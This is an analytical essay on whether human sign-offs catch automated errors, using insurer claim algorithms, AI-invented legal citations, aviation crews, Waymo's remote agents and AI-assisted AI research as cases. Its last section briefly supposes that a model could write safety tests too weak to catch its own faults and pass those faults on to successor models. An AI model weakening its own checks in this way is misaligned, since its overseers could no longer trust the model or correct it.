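Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits that followed misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. It has also said PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it reviews common, low-cost procedures after patients have had them. If so, a wrong denial does limited harm because it leaves the patient with a bill but doesn't prevent treatment, though this doesn't show that anyone examined the claims.

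The models would not predict a doctor at this step, because software matches codes well and the insurer has little to lose from a mistake. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a $200 claim, and one patient in 20 appeals and wins. The insurer keeps $190 on average, before the cost of handling appeals. With a careful review, it would lose that $190 and also have to pay for the doctor's time. The borne loss is negative, so under the rule for a profitable check, the insurer wouldn't want this check even if it were free. When an employer funds the plan, the employer keeps the $190, but the insurer still avoids paying for the doctor's time.

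Two Cigna members sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The case raises the question of whether a person must conduct the individual review that state law requires or an algorithm can, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). The plaintiffs also say that Cigna's policies falsely promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. A judge later gave Cigna a partial win, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In January 2026, the case was still among the healthcare AI disputes to watch that year, according to Law360's *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corp., et al*.

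### UnitedHealth: predicting how long a patient needs care

In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used its nH Predict tool to override doctors' decisions and wrongly stop paying for care that patients still needed. The tool estimates how long someone will need care after leaving the hospital, for example in a nursing facility. Both patients had been in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the government's health coverage for older people.

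The company denies this. A spokesperson for its Optum subsidiary said the tool is a guide that helps staff tell families and providers what care a patient may need. The spokesperson said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

The complaint alleges that patients won more than 90% of their appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, of every 100,000 patients denied, 200 appeal and about 180 win. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% rate can't be applied to the other denials. But if even 10% of those were wrong, nearly 10,000 patients would have lost care they were entitled to, about 55 times as many as won it back.

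The families also allege that managers told staff to keep nursing-facility stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted. If that is true, reviewers risked missing a target by disagreeing with the tool and risked very little by wrongly agreeing with it.

The court has not decided whether these allegations are true. Judge John Tunheim found that federal Medicare law overrides several of the plaintiffs' legal claims, but he let two go ahead. Those two rest on UnitedHealthcare's description of who makes claim decisions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (August 2026), the plaintiffs argue that nH Predict replaced the claims review their premiums paid for. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether people reviewed claims as promised, and less about the tool's accuracy.

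In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, under Magistrate Judge Elkins's (2026) *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*.

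### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Before the Cigna report appeared, California and many other states already required doctors to review patients' files, according to Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits insurers from letting AI software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must decide after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. The software may not rely only on data about groups of patients.

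The law doesn't stop software from approving requests. Requiring sign-off only for denials is sensible, because insurers lose money on wrong approvals and will look for them anyway. Wrong denials harm the patient instead, so insurers need an outside reason to look for them.

Texas and Arizona have similar laws. Texas bars automated systems from making a denial, even in part, and Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgment. None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. To know whether a doctor examined a file, a regulator would need records of who opened it and for how long. State laws also don't cover Medicare Advantage or most plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law governs those.

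In January 2026, traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, began a trial of AI-assisted approvals. Until then, it had rarely required approval before treatment. In the trial, planned for six years in six states, private companies use AI to review requests for a short list of procedures that the government considers prone to waste, such as some skin substitutes and knee operations. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request.

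However, the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. If the share were 15%, a company would earn $750 for refusing a $5,000 operation and nothing for approving it. Doctors can resubmit a refused request, and the companies' pay also depends on measures of quality, both of which weaken the incentive. But the clinician who is supposed to catch wrong refusals still works for a company that profits from refusals.

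### How invented citations get past a lawyer

Under the older wording of Rule 11, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), a lawyer's signature on a federal court filing certified that the lawyer had read the document and, after "reasonable inquiry", believed it to be well grounded. The rule still requires lawyers to inquire into both the facts and the legal arguments.

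A language model asked for precedents can produce a convincing name, date and page number for a case that doesn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent example, lawyers cited at least six such cases, according to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the court questioned them, they submitted what they said were copies of the decisions. The copies couldn't reveal the mistake because ChatGPT had written them too. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

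The opposing lawyer and the judge then have a chance to catch an invented citation. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check, but they can miss it too. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the other side noticed the fabrications only after the court demanded an explanation, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. Charlotin's database also includes false material that judges introduced themselves.

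The errors are also getting harder to spot. In a February opinion, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) noted that AI now often attributes false quotes to real cases. The brief in *Fletcher* contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Someone who only confirmed that the cases existed would have missed many of these errors. The court fined the only lawyer who signed the brief $2,500, and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming.

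### How many cases are known

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings worldwide by November 23, 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK. These are decisions in which a court addressed the hallucinations, and many ended in a warning.

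Most of the people involved are not lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the database in October and found 1,492 US cases, 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by then.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* reports about one documented case of AI hallucination for every 41,000 cases filed in the US since the start of 2023. Clio, which sells software to lawyers, acknowledges that this leaves out errors nobody caught. Most of those 41,000 cases may also have involved no AI, so the rate doesn't measure how often lawyers miss an invented citation in front of them.

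### Why lawyers skip a cheap check

Checking that a case exists costs much less than checking that it supports the argument. For a brief with 20 citations and a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour, looking up each case for one minute costs $100, while reading each for 15 minutes costs $1,500. Lawyers have a duty to the court to check that the cases support the argument. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, wrote in a 2026 order that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason", according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

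Vaquill AI found a median penalty of $3,000 among the US lawyer cases with a recorded dollar amount, counting both fines and awards of legal fees. If that were all a lawyer could lose, the quick check would be worth its cost only if it cut the chance of a penalty by more than about 3.3 percentage points, and the full reading only if it cut the chance by more than 50 points.

The real chance is probably far lower. If lawyers filed unchecked AI work in just 1% of US cases, Clio's rate implies that courts documented an error in about one in 410 of those. The average penalty for skipping the check would then be about $7, or less than two minutes of the lawyer's time. The 1% is a guess, and some lawyers lose far more than $3,000. The largest amount in Vaquill AI's count is $110,204, and in June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months. A lawyer may also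 lose clients. Still, the fine alone gives lawyers little reason to read 20 cases.

Few lawyers probably make this calculation. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn studied 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that many hadn't understood that AI tools can produce inaccurate results. Some relied on work from colleagues, and many were short of time. Half of the firms involved were solo practices, and another 40% had 25 lawyers or fewer. Small practices dominate the profession, which may partly explain these figures, but a lawyer working alone also has nobody to check the citations before filing.

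Tools made for lawyers don't remove the problem. A 2025 article by Magesh and co-authors found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up real documents before answering, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Newer systems are probably better, but a lawyer whose tool has been right about the last 200 citations has less reason to look up the next one.

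Experiments with other kinds of work suggest that people don't always check AI's answers, even when they know the risk. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University study that warned students about ChatGPT's mistakes with academic sources and with math. After the warning, students checked its summaries of sources more often, but they didn't check its math significantly more, and some already trusted it there. Some also said the time limit kept them from checking. In an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, feedback on each answer and cash for correct ones made people follow faulty AI less often, but they still sometimes followed it. Having money at stake therefore seems to make people more careful, but not reliable.

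### Have sanctions changed what lawyers do?

Robert reports that the number of known cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Part of this fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases from the third quarter. In May he told Scientific American that the count had levelled off at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, but by November the first-quarter count was 462, which suggests that he keeps adding older cases.

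Even if the fall is real, sanctions may not have caused it. Charlotin mostly credits better AI. Fines could have contributed, but the number of US cases involving lawyers rose steeply for more than two years after the widely reported fine in *Mata*. The Fifth Circuit, which decided *Fletcher*, wrote in February that the problem was getting worse despite news stories, training courses and warnings from judges.

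Sanctions may work better on the lawyers who receive them. The legal writer Bryan Garner argues in *Bryan Garner on Words* that someone who has paid a fine is unlikely to skip the check again. Pfefferkorn found only five lawyers with more than one case, although one of them had four in 30 days. The lawyer in *Fletcher* filed her brief about three months after a judge in another case found that she had acted recklessly but did not fine her. A lawyer in Alabama promised not to repeat the mistake and then cited nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

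*Reasonable or Overreach?* (Artigliere and Hamilton, 2025) questions harsh sanctions for these errors because the substantive harm is typically minimal. That fairly describes the errors that courts catch, which mostly waste time. The worst loss would come from an error that nobody catches, such as a false precedent that leads a parent to lose custody of a child, or one that a judge adopts and other courts then cite.

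### Comparing the two signatures

| | Insurer's doctor (PxDx, as reported) | Lawyer signing a brief |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses from a missed error | Mainly the patient | The client, the opponent and the court, plus the lawyer if someone notices |
| Time for a proper check | Minutes with the patient's file | A minute to find the case, longer to read it |
| Who else may find the error | The patient, by appealing | The opposing lawyer and the judge |
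| Evidence on the check | 1.2 seconds on average | No measured catch rate |

The contrast weakly supports the idea that signers examine more when errors have consequences for them. The doctors spent too little time to properly examine the cases, and most lawyers presumably do read what they cite. But insurance and litigation differ in many other ways, and nobody has measured what share of errors signers catch in either. A court could measure this share for filings by checking every citation in a random sample, including filings that no opponent has challenged.

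Lawyers can be penalized for errors in court filings largely because the errors are easy to prove. Anyone with a legal database can show that a cited case doesn't exist. Showing that an insurance denial was wrong because the patient needed ten more days of nursing care takes medical records and an expert, and the patient may be too ill to appeal. Signers are therefore most likely to be penalized in the field where their work is already easy to check.

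A check that takes very little effort may not need a person. Charlotin has built software that looks for invented references, and a court could run a program like this on every filing. Lawyers would then have more time to read the cases, which is harder to automate, but they might also take a clean result as proof that the brief was sound.

Some courts have tried asking for more signatures instead. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring everyone who files a document to certify that they hadn't used AI or that a person had checked its output, but decided that existing duties were enough. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 state rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. An extra certification might remind a lawyer who forgot to check, but it does little about one who already signed the filing without reading it.

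### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on the conditions in which people work. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, set prices for health insurance or help judges research the law. A lawyer's own research tool is not on the list. Companies that build high-risk systems have to design them so that the person overseeing them can

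- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely.

How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and how people use it. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, two qualified people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organizations using high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

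These duties were due to apply to most uses on the high-risk list in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2027. For AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, lawmakers moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. As a result, no one has yet seen how regulators will enforce these duties.

A doctor with 1.2 seconds per case would struggle to meet any of these aims except perhaps the last. But the Act doesn't set a minimum review time or catch rate either, so a company could train its overseers well and still give them too many cases. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly how to meet the requirement or who the overseer should be. A regulator could look for overloaded overseers by asking how many cases each one handles and how often they disagree with the AI.

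### The value of a signature that catches little

Even when the signer was careless, a signature gives people someone to question. In *Fletcher*, the court asked the lawyer who had signed the brief how she had verified it. When she described no steps, the court concluded that she had taken none. In the Cigna case, a patient became suspicious of a vaguely worded denial signed by a named medical director. His claim was one of about 60,000 that she had denied in a single month. The members suing Cigna and UnitedHealth would lack one of their main arguments if the companies had never promised that people would make the decisions.

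A named decision-maker also makes it easier to appeal, and appeals can correct more errors than the sign-off does. Suppose an insurer is about to issue 1,000 wrong denials and its doctors catch 5% of them, leaving 950. If 10% of those patients appeal and 80% of them win, appeals correct another 76, compared with the doctors' 50. Doubling the share who appeal would correct 76 more, while doubling the doctors' catch rate would correct a net 46 more. Appeals work only if the denial letter gives a reason the patient can dispute and the patient can wait for the answer.

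Required sign-offs risk putting the blame on someone who had no real chance to find the error. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A firm can pay for a signature, leave the reviewer no time to read, and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Courts can take this into account. In a Delaware case in November 2026, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities, but sanctioned only two. The third, a local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute, but still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

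## Aircraft and driverless cars: two answers to the same risk

A person who takes over a plane or a car may have only seconds to work out what is wrong, whereas a lawyer can check a citation hours before filing a brief. A single error can kill people in either vehicle, but the two industries give humans different roles. Airliners still carry two pilots, although they have had reliable autopilots for decades. Driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel, and a small remote staff responds when the cars' software requests guidance.

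If people keep the tasks where they most outperform machines, airlines should want to remove a pilot during cruise, the long middle part of a flight that the autopilot handles well. Taxi companies should let the car drive once it drives better than an attentive person, and keep people for situations it handles poorly. Companies in both industries have tried this, but regulators have so far let only the taxi companies go ahead.

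### What two pilots do while the autopilot flies

One pilot flies the plane, usually by giving instructions to the autopilot, while the other talks to air traffic control and checks the first pilot's actions. During cruise, both pilots also steer around storms, respond to faults and medical emergencies, and decide where to land if the plane can't continue. European rules require two pilots on any commercial jet, and on other commercial planes with more than nine passenger seats.

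Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during cruise while the other flies alone for two hours or more. Pilots may already nap for up to 45 minutes, but long flights often carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can rest properly, and airlines could save money by carrying fewer of these extra pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), which drew on interviews, a survey, earlier research and two simulator experiments. It concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that one pilot in cruise would be as safe as two.

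| What a second pilot provides | Proposed substitute | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Notices a colleague's sudden illness, in about 90 seconds on average in one simulation | Sensors, or visits from cabin crew | Sensors are less accurate, and cabin crew may come too late |
| Checks decisions and actions | Software, or the pilot's own second look | Neither covers every situation that matters |
| Helps immediately in an emergency | Waking the resting pilot | Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes |
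| Takes over during toilet breaks | None | Healthy pilots go about every two hours |

The simulator results were less worrying than the table. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as usual, though few pilots took part and they had trouble working as a team again. In the other experiment, a pilot dealing alone with a medical emergency made a mistake in choosing where to land, and the crew corrected it only after the resting pilot returned. This is a single case, but a second pilot is there to catch this kind of error.

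The study doesn't show that the arrangement is unsafe. The researchers couldn't judge some planned systems because manufacturers hadn't shared details of them. But EASA's test is whether a smaller crew would be at least as safe, so missing evidence counts against the change.

EASA had already moved its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). It now says that new cockpit technology must first be shown to help in planes with two pilots. The *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) listed EASA's work on rules for such "smart cockpits" as on hold. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union that has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs as well as passengers, believes the pressure for smaller crews continues (ALPA, 2025). Meanwhile, EASA is moving toward specific requirements for AI in aviation, according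 to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). For now, cockpits will probably get more automation and keep two pilots.

In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration ended a 40-year-old exemption that let certain Cessna Citation business jets, about 1,250 in all, fly with one pilot (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (aero.de, 2026) lists fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the exemption's conditions among the reasons. These planes are very different from a new airliner, but a regulator that allowed one pilot in cruise would also depend on airlines following its conditions.

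### Crews who had to take over suddenly

Having two pilots at the controls doesn't guarantee that they can save the plane. On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The plane had three of these sensors in case one failed, but ice could block all of them.

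The crew could have kept the plane level until the readings recovered, which took about a minute. Instead, one co-pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he couldn't work out what was happening either. The plane hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

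France's accident investigators, the BEA, found in 2012 that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The autopilot had taken away their practice, and then it returned the task when it was hardest. This worked against the focus mechanism, by which pilots should do their remaining tasks better when an autopilot does the routine flying. The second co-pilot was a weak check on the first because he was looking at the same confusing instruments.

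Boeing relied on the crew of its 737 MAX in a different way. It added software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software used one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing counted on pilots to recognize the problem and stop it, but left MCAS out of their manual. A US House committee reported in 2020 that official guidance was based on pilots responding within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

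The software, MCAS, contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The day before the first crash, another crew had the same fault on the same plane. That crew, which had a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. Three cases are too few to estimate how often pilots would catch the fault, but one success in three is a very poor record for a safeguard that the design depended on.

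The most harmful mistake on the 737 MAX happened on the ground, years before pilots had to deal with it. An engineer or regulator who asked what MCAS would do with a faulty sensor could have protected every 737 MAX, whereas a crew could at best save its own plane.

### Why watching a reliable car is so hard

Companies that test self-driving cars often put a person behind the wheel to take over if the software fails. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path.

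The operator was looking at a phone until about a second before the crash, which an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid. But Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars some months earlier, and managers rarely checked recordings of operators. The company had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She was clearly at fault for watching her phone, but she also came close to being what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", because Uber had given her a job that people do badly.

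People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that volunteers watching a test display began to miss more signals within half an hour. A safety driver may go weeks without seeing a serious fault, and the job seems safer with each uneventful day.

As a result, a better car may improve safety less than expected. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every ten shifts and its driver catches 90% of them. If engineers reduce the car's mistakes to one every hundred shifts, but the driver relaxes and catches only half, the number of uncaught mistakes falls by half rather than by 90%. If the driver stops catching any, the better car is no safer than the old one.

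### A taxi that asks for help

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has removed the person behind the wheel. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In September, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

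The car makes the driving decisions and can request advice from a remote agent when a situation is ambiguous. In February, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). Agents in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines advise the car but don't steer it. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

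This avoids the problem in Tempe, since nobody has to watch an uneventful road. But people can help only when the car detects a problem and has time to request help. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car traveling at 17 mph braked but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. The remote agent called 911 after the collision, the NTSB reports, and couldn't have done anything useful before it.

An agent's wrong answer can also lead a car to reverse a correct decision. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had active signals, and the agent replied "No". The car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed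 the bus, and nobody crashed.

All seven companies questioned by Senator Edward J. Markey's office refused to say how often remote staff help their cars, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The companies also said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this didn't happen in Austin. Average one-way communication delays ranged from about a tenth of a second to three-tenths. At 35 mph, a car travels about 15 feet in three-tenths of a second, so remote advice is much safer for a car that has already stopped.

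The cars' overall crash record is still good. In a 2025 study, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The human rates came mostly from police reports, which the researchers adjusted for unreported injuries.

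Waymo employees led the study. Its average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so a sober taxi driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The study also covers too few miles for a firm conclusion about deaths. US drivers have about 1.2 fatalities per 100 million miles, so it would take about 250 million miles without a death to show convincingly that a fleet was safer. The results cover the cars and their remote staff together, so they can't show how much the staff contribute.

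### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights at major intersections. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

The cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes requested confirmation from a human agent that it was safe to go, and the power cut caused many of these requests at about the same time. Agents fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over.

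A small staff is enough when cars need help for unrelated reasons. Suppose each of 3,000 cars requests help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. On average, 25 agents will be busy. If the requests are independent, as the simple arithmetic of compounding errors assumes, the cars will almost never need more than 70 agents at once.

Suppose the power fails in a city with 1,000 of those cars, and each sends a question after every five minutes of driving. Answering them all immediately, along with questions from other cities, would take about 108 agents. With only 70 agents, each car in the city would stop for more than four minutes every time it sent a question, and about 470 cars would be stopped in the street at any moment.

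A larger fleet could be more fragile in a power cut. To answer immediately 99.8% of the time on ordinary days, the company needs about 40 agents for 3,000 cars, which is 60% above average demand. For 20,000 cars it needs about 205, only 23% above average demand, because random peaks are proportionally smaller in a large fleet. As the fleet grows, a manager could therefore reduce the number of agents per car without slowing answers on ordinary days, but the company would have proportionally less spare capacity in the next power cut.

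Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, said it showed the need to regulate how companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

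More agents would help only while the cars can reach them, and the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen cars could block streets after an earthquake or during a fire. A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that some of the stopped cars in San Francisco were blocking each other, which is hard to fix if agents handle each car separately. Stopping is usually safest for a single car that can't handle a situation, but it can be dangerous when hundreds stop at once.

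Waymo's main remedy was to reduce its cars' requests for human confirmation by giving them information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. In the example, if each car sent a request after ten minutes of driving instead of five, about 64 agents could keep up. The drawback is that cars will cross more dark intersections without a person confirming the decision. Waymo had introduced those confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, but they became a hazard as the fleet grew.

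### Why planes kept their pilots and taxis didn't

An airliner crash can kill hundreds of people, while a taxi crash usually kills one or two at most. This difference affects how much it is worth spending on a human operator. Suppose a second pilot costs $200 an hour on a plane with 200 people, and society values each life at $10 million. The second pilot is worth the cost if they prevent at least one crash with no survivors in every 10 million hours. The airline association IATA counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. If flights average two hours, the second pilot is worth keeping if removing them would at least slightly more than double that accident rate.

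A safety driver in a taxi is much harder to justify. At 25 mph, human driving results in about one death every 3.3 million hours. Not counting injuries and damage, preventing all of these deaths would be worth about $3 per hour of driving, far less than a driver's wage.

But the number of lives at risk can't be the whole explanation, because some trains carry hundreds of passengers without a driver. The metro in Lille, France, has done so since 1983.

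| | Airliner | Driverless taxi | Driverless metro |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk in one accident | Hundreds | A few | Hundreds |
| Can it stop when something is wrong? | Not in the air | Usually | Nearly always |
| People on board to operate it | Two pilots | None | None |

Differences in the ability to stop could explain all three cases. A metro train runs on a closed track and can brake and wait for staff. A taxi can usually stop too, so a confusing situation causes only a delay. Under the O-ring function, a failure can at worst make the output worthless. That is roughly true of a taxi ride that ends with a safe stop, but badly wrong for a plane that loses its autopilot over the Atlantic, where it cannot stop.

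The time available to react also matters, mainly because it affects where people can help. A pilot in cruise often has minutes, so a second person can question a decision before it is too late. When a child runs into the road, a driverless car has only a second or two, which is too little time for a remote agent to understand the scene. Driverless taxi companies therefore use people where the car can wait, whether or not a mistake there would do the most damage. The O-ring models don't include time, so they can't distinguish a task that people do well from one they would do well if they had more time.

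Liability explains less of the difference. The 737 MAX crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, so the company had a lot to lose and still made the error. Robotaxi companies also face large losses. After one of Cruise's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, later closed the robotaxi business. Firms in both industries bear enough of the loss to care about ordinary crashes.

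Regulation is the direct reason airliners keep a second pilot during cruise, since manufacturers would like to try flying that phase with only one. Aviation regulators demand evidence that a smaller crew would be as safe as the current one, which is already very safe. Driverless taxis have an easier standard to meet, because human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States. No federal standards cover the taxis' remote staff, although Senator Markey's office has promised a bill to set some. The O-ring models correctly predict that manufacturers want fewer pilots, but they would be wrong about how many are in the cockpit.

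These rules mostly concern people who deal with one vehicle at a time. A remote agent who answers one car's question is unlikely to notice a fault that thousands of cars share. In December 2025, a month before the school bus incident in Austin, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars because they had been passing stopped school buses. Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, had reported the pattern.

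## AI companies' own research: who checks the next model

Waymo could recall the software that drove past school buses and replace it in every car. A fault in an AI model may be harder to remove, because AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. If a model writes a safety test too weak to catch its own fault and nobody notices, a successor with the same fault may pass the test and help build the model after that.

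### What people still do

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing which ideas to test, designing the experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Designing an experiment includes writing its code and collecting its data. After enough experiments have worked, the company trains a full-size model, tests it and decides whether to release it.

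At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most production code by October 2026, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Across Google, AI generates 75% of new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

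Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. At OpenAI, an AI monitor has reviewed tens of millions of interactions by internal coding agents, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*.

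These figures don't measure how well anyone checks the work. A person who types an instruction and accepts whatever comes back has steered a change and would count toward DeepMind's 88%.

Companies also formally sign off on major decisions, such as starting a large training run. Chan and colleagues suggest asking the people who make these decisions whether AI proposed the options, did the analysis or drafted the memo. Someone who approves a training run after reading only an AI-written memo is like the data scientist who checks a draft report without seeing the data.

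### Why people still choose the experiments

At Anthropic, people mostly outperform AI in "research taste", which includes judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The O-ring models therefore predict that people will keep making these choices. The company says its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

Scarce computing time makes those choices more valuable. Suppose a company can run 100 large experiments a year, and 20% of them lead to an improvement. If a researcher's choices raise that to 30%, the company gains ten more improvements a year, as many as it would get from 50 extra experiments at the 20% rate.

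Evidence from ordinary software also suggests that human work limits what AI can add. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that large gains in coding only partly carried through to released software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for illustration, then

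output = (0.5 × AI effort⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

With human effort unchanged, ten times as much AI effort raises output by only 26%, and even unlimited AI effort adds practically nothing more.

This could explain two statements from Google DeepMind that seem to conflict. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. In November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI may have sped up several steps while slower human work still limited the overall pace. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu also said people would keep overseeing the process.

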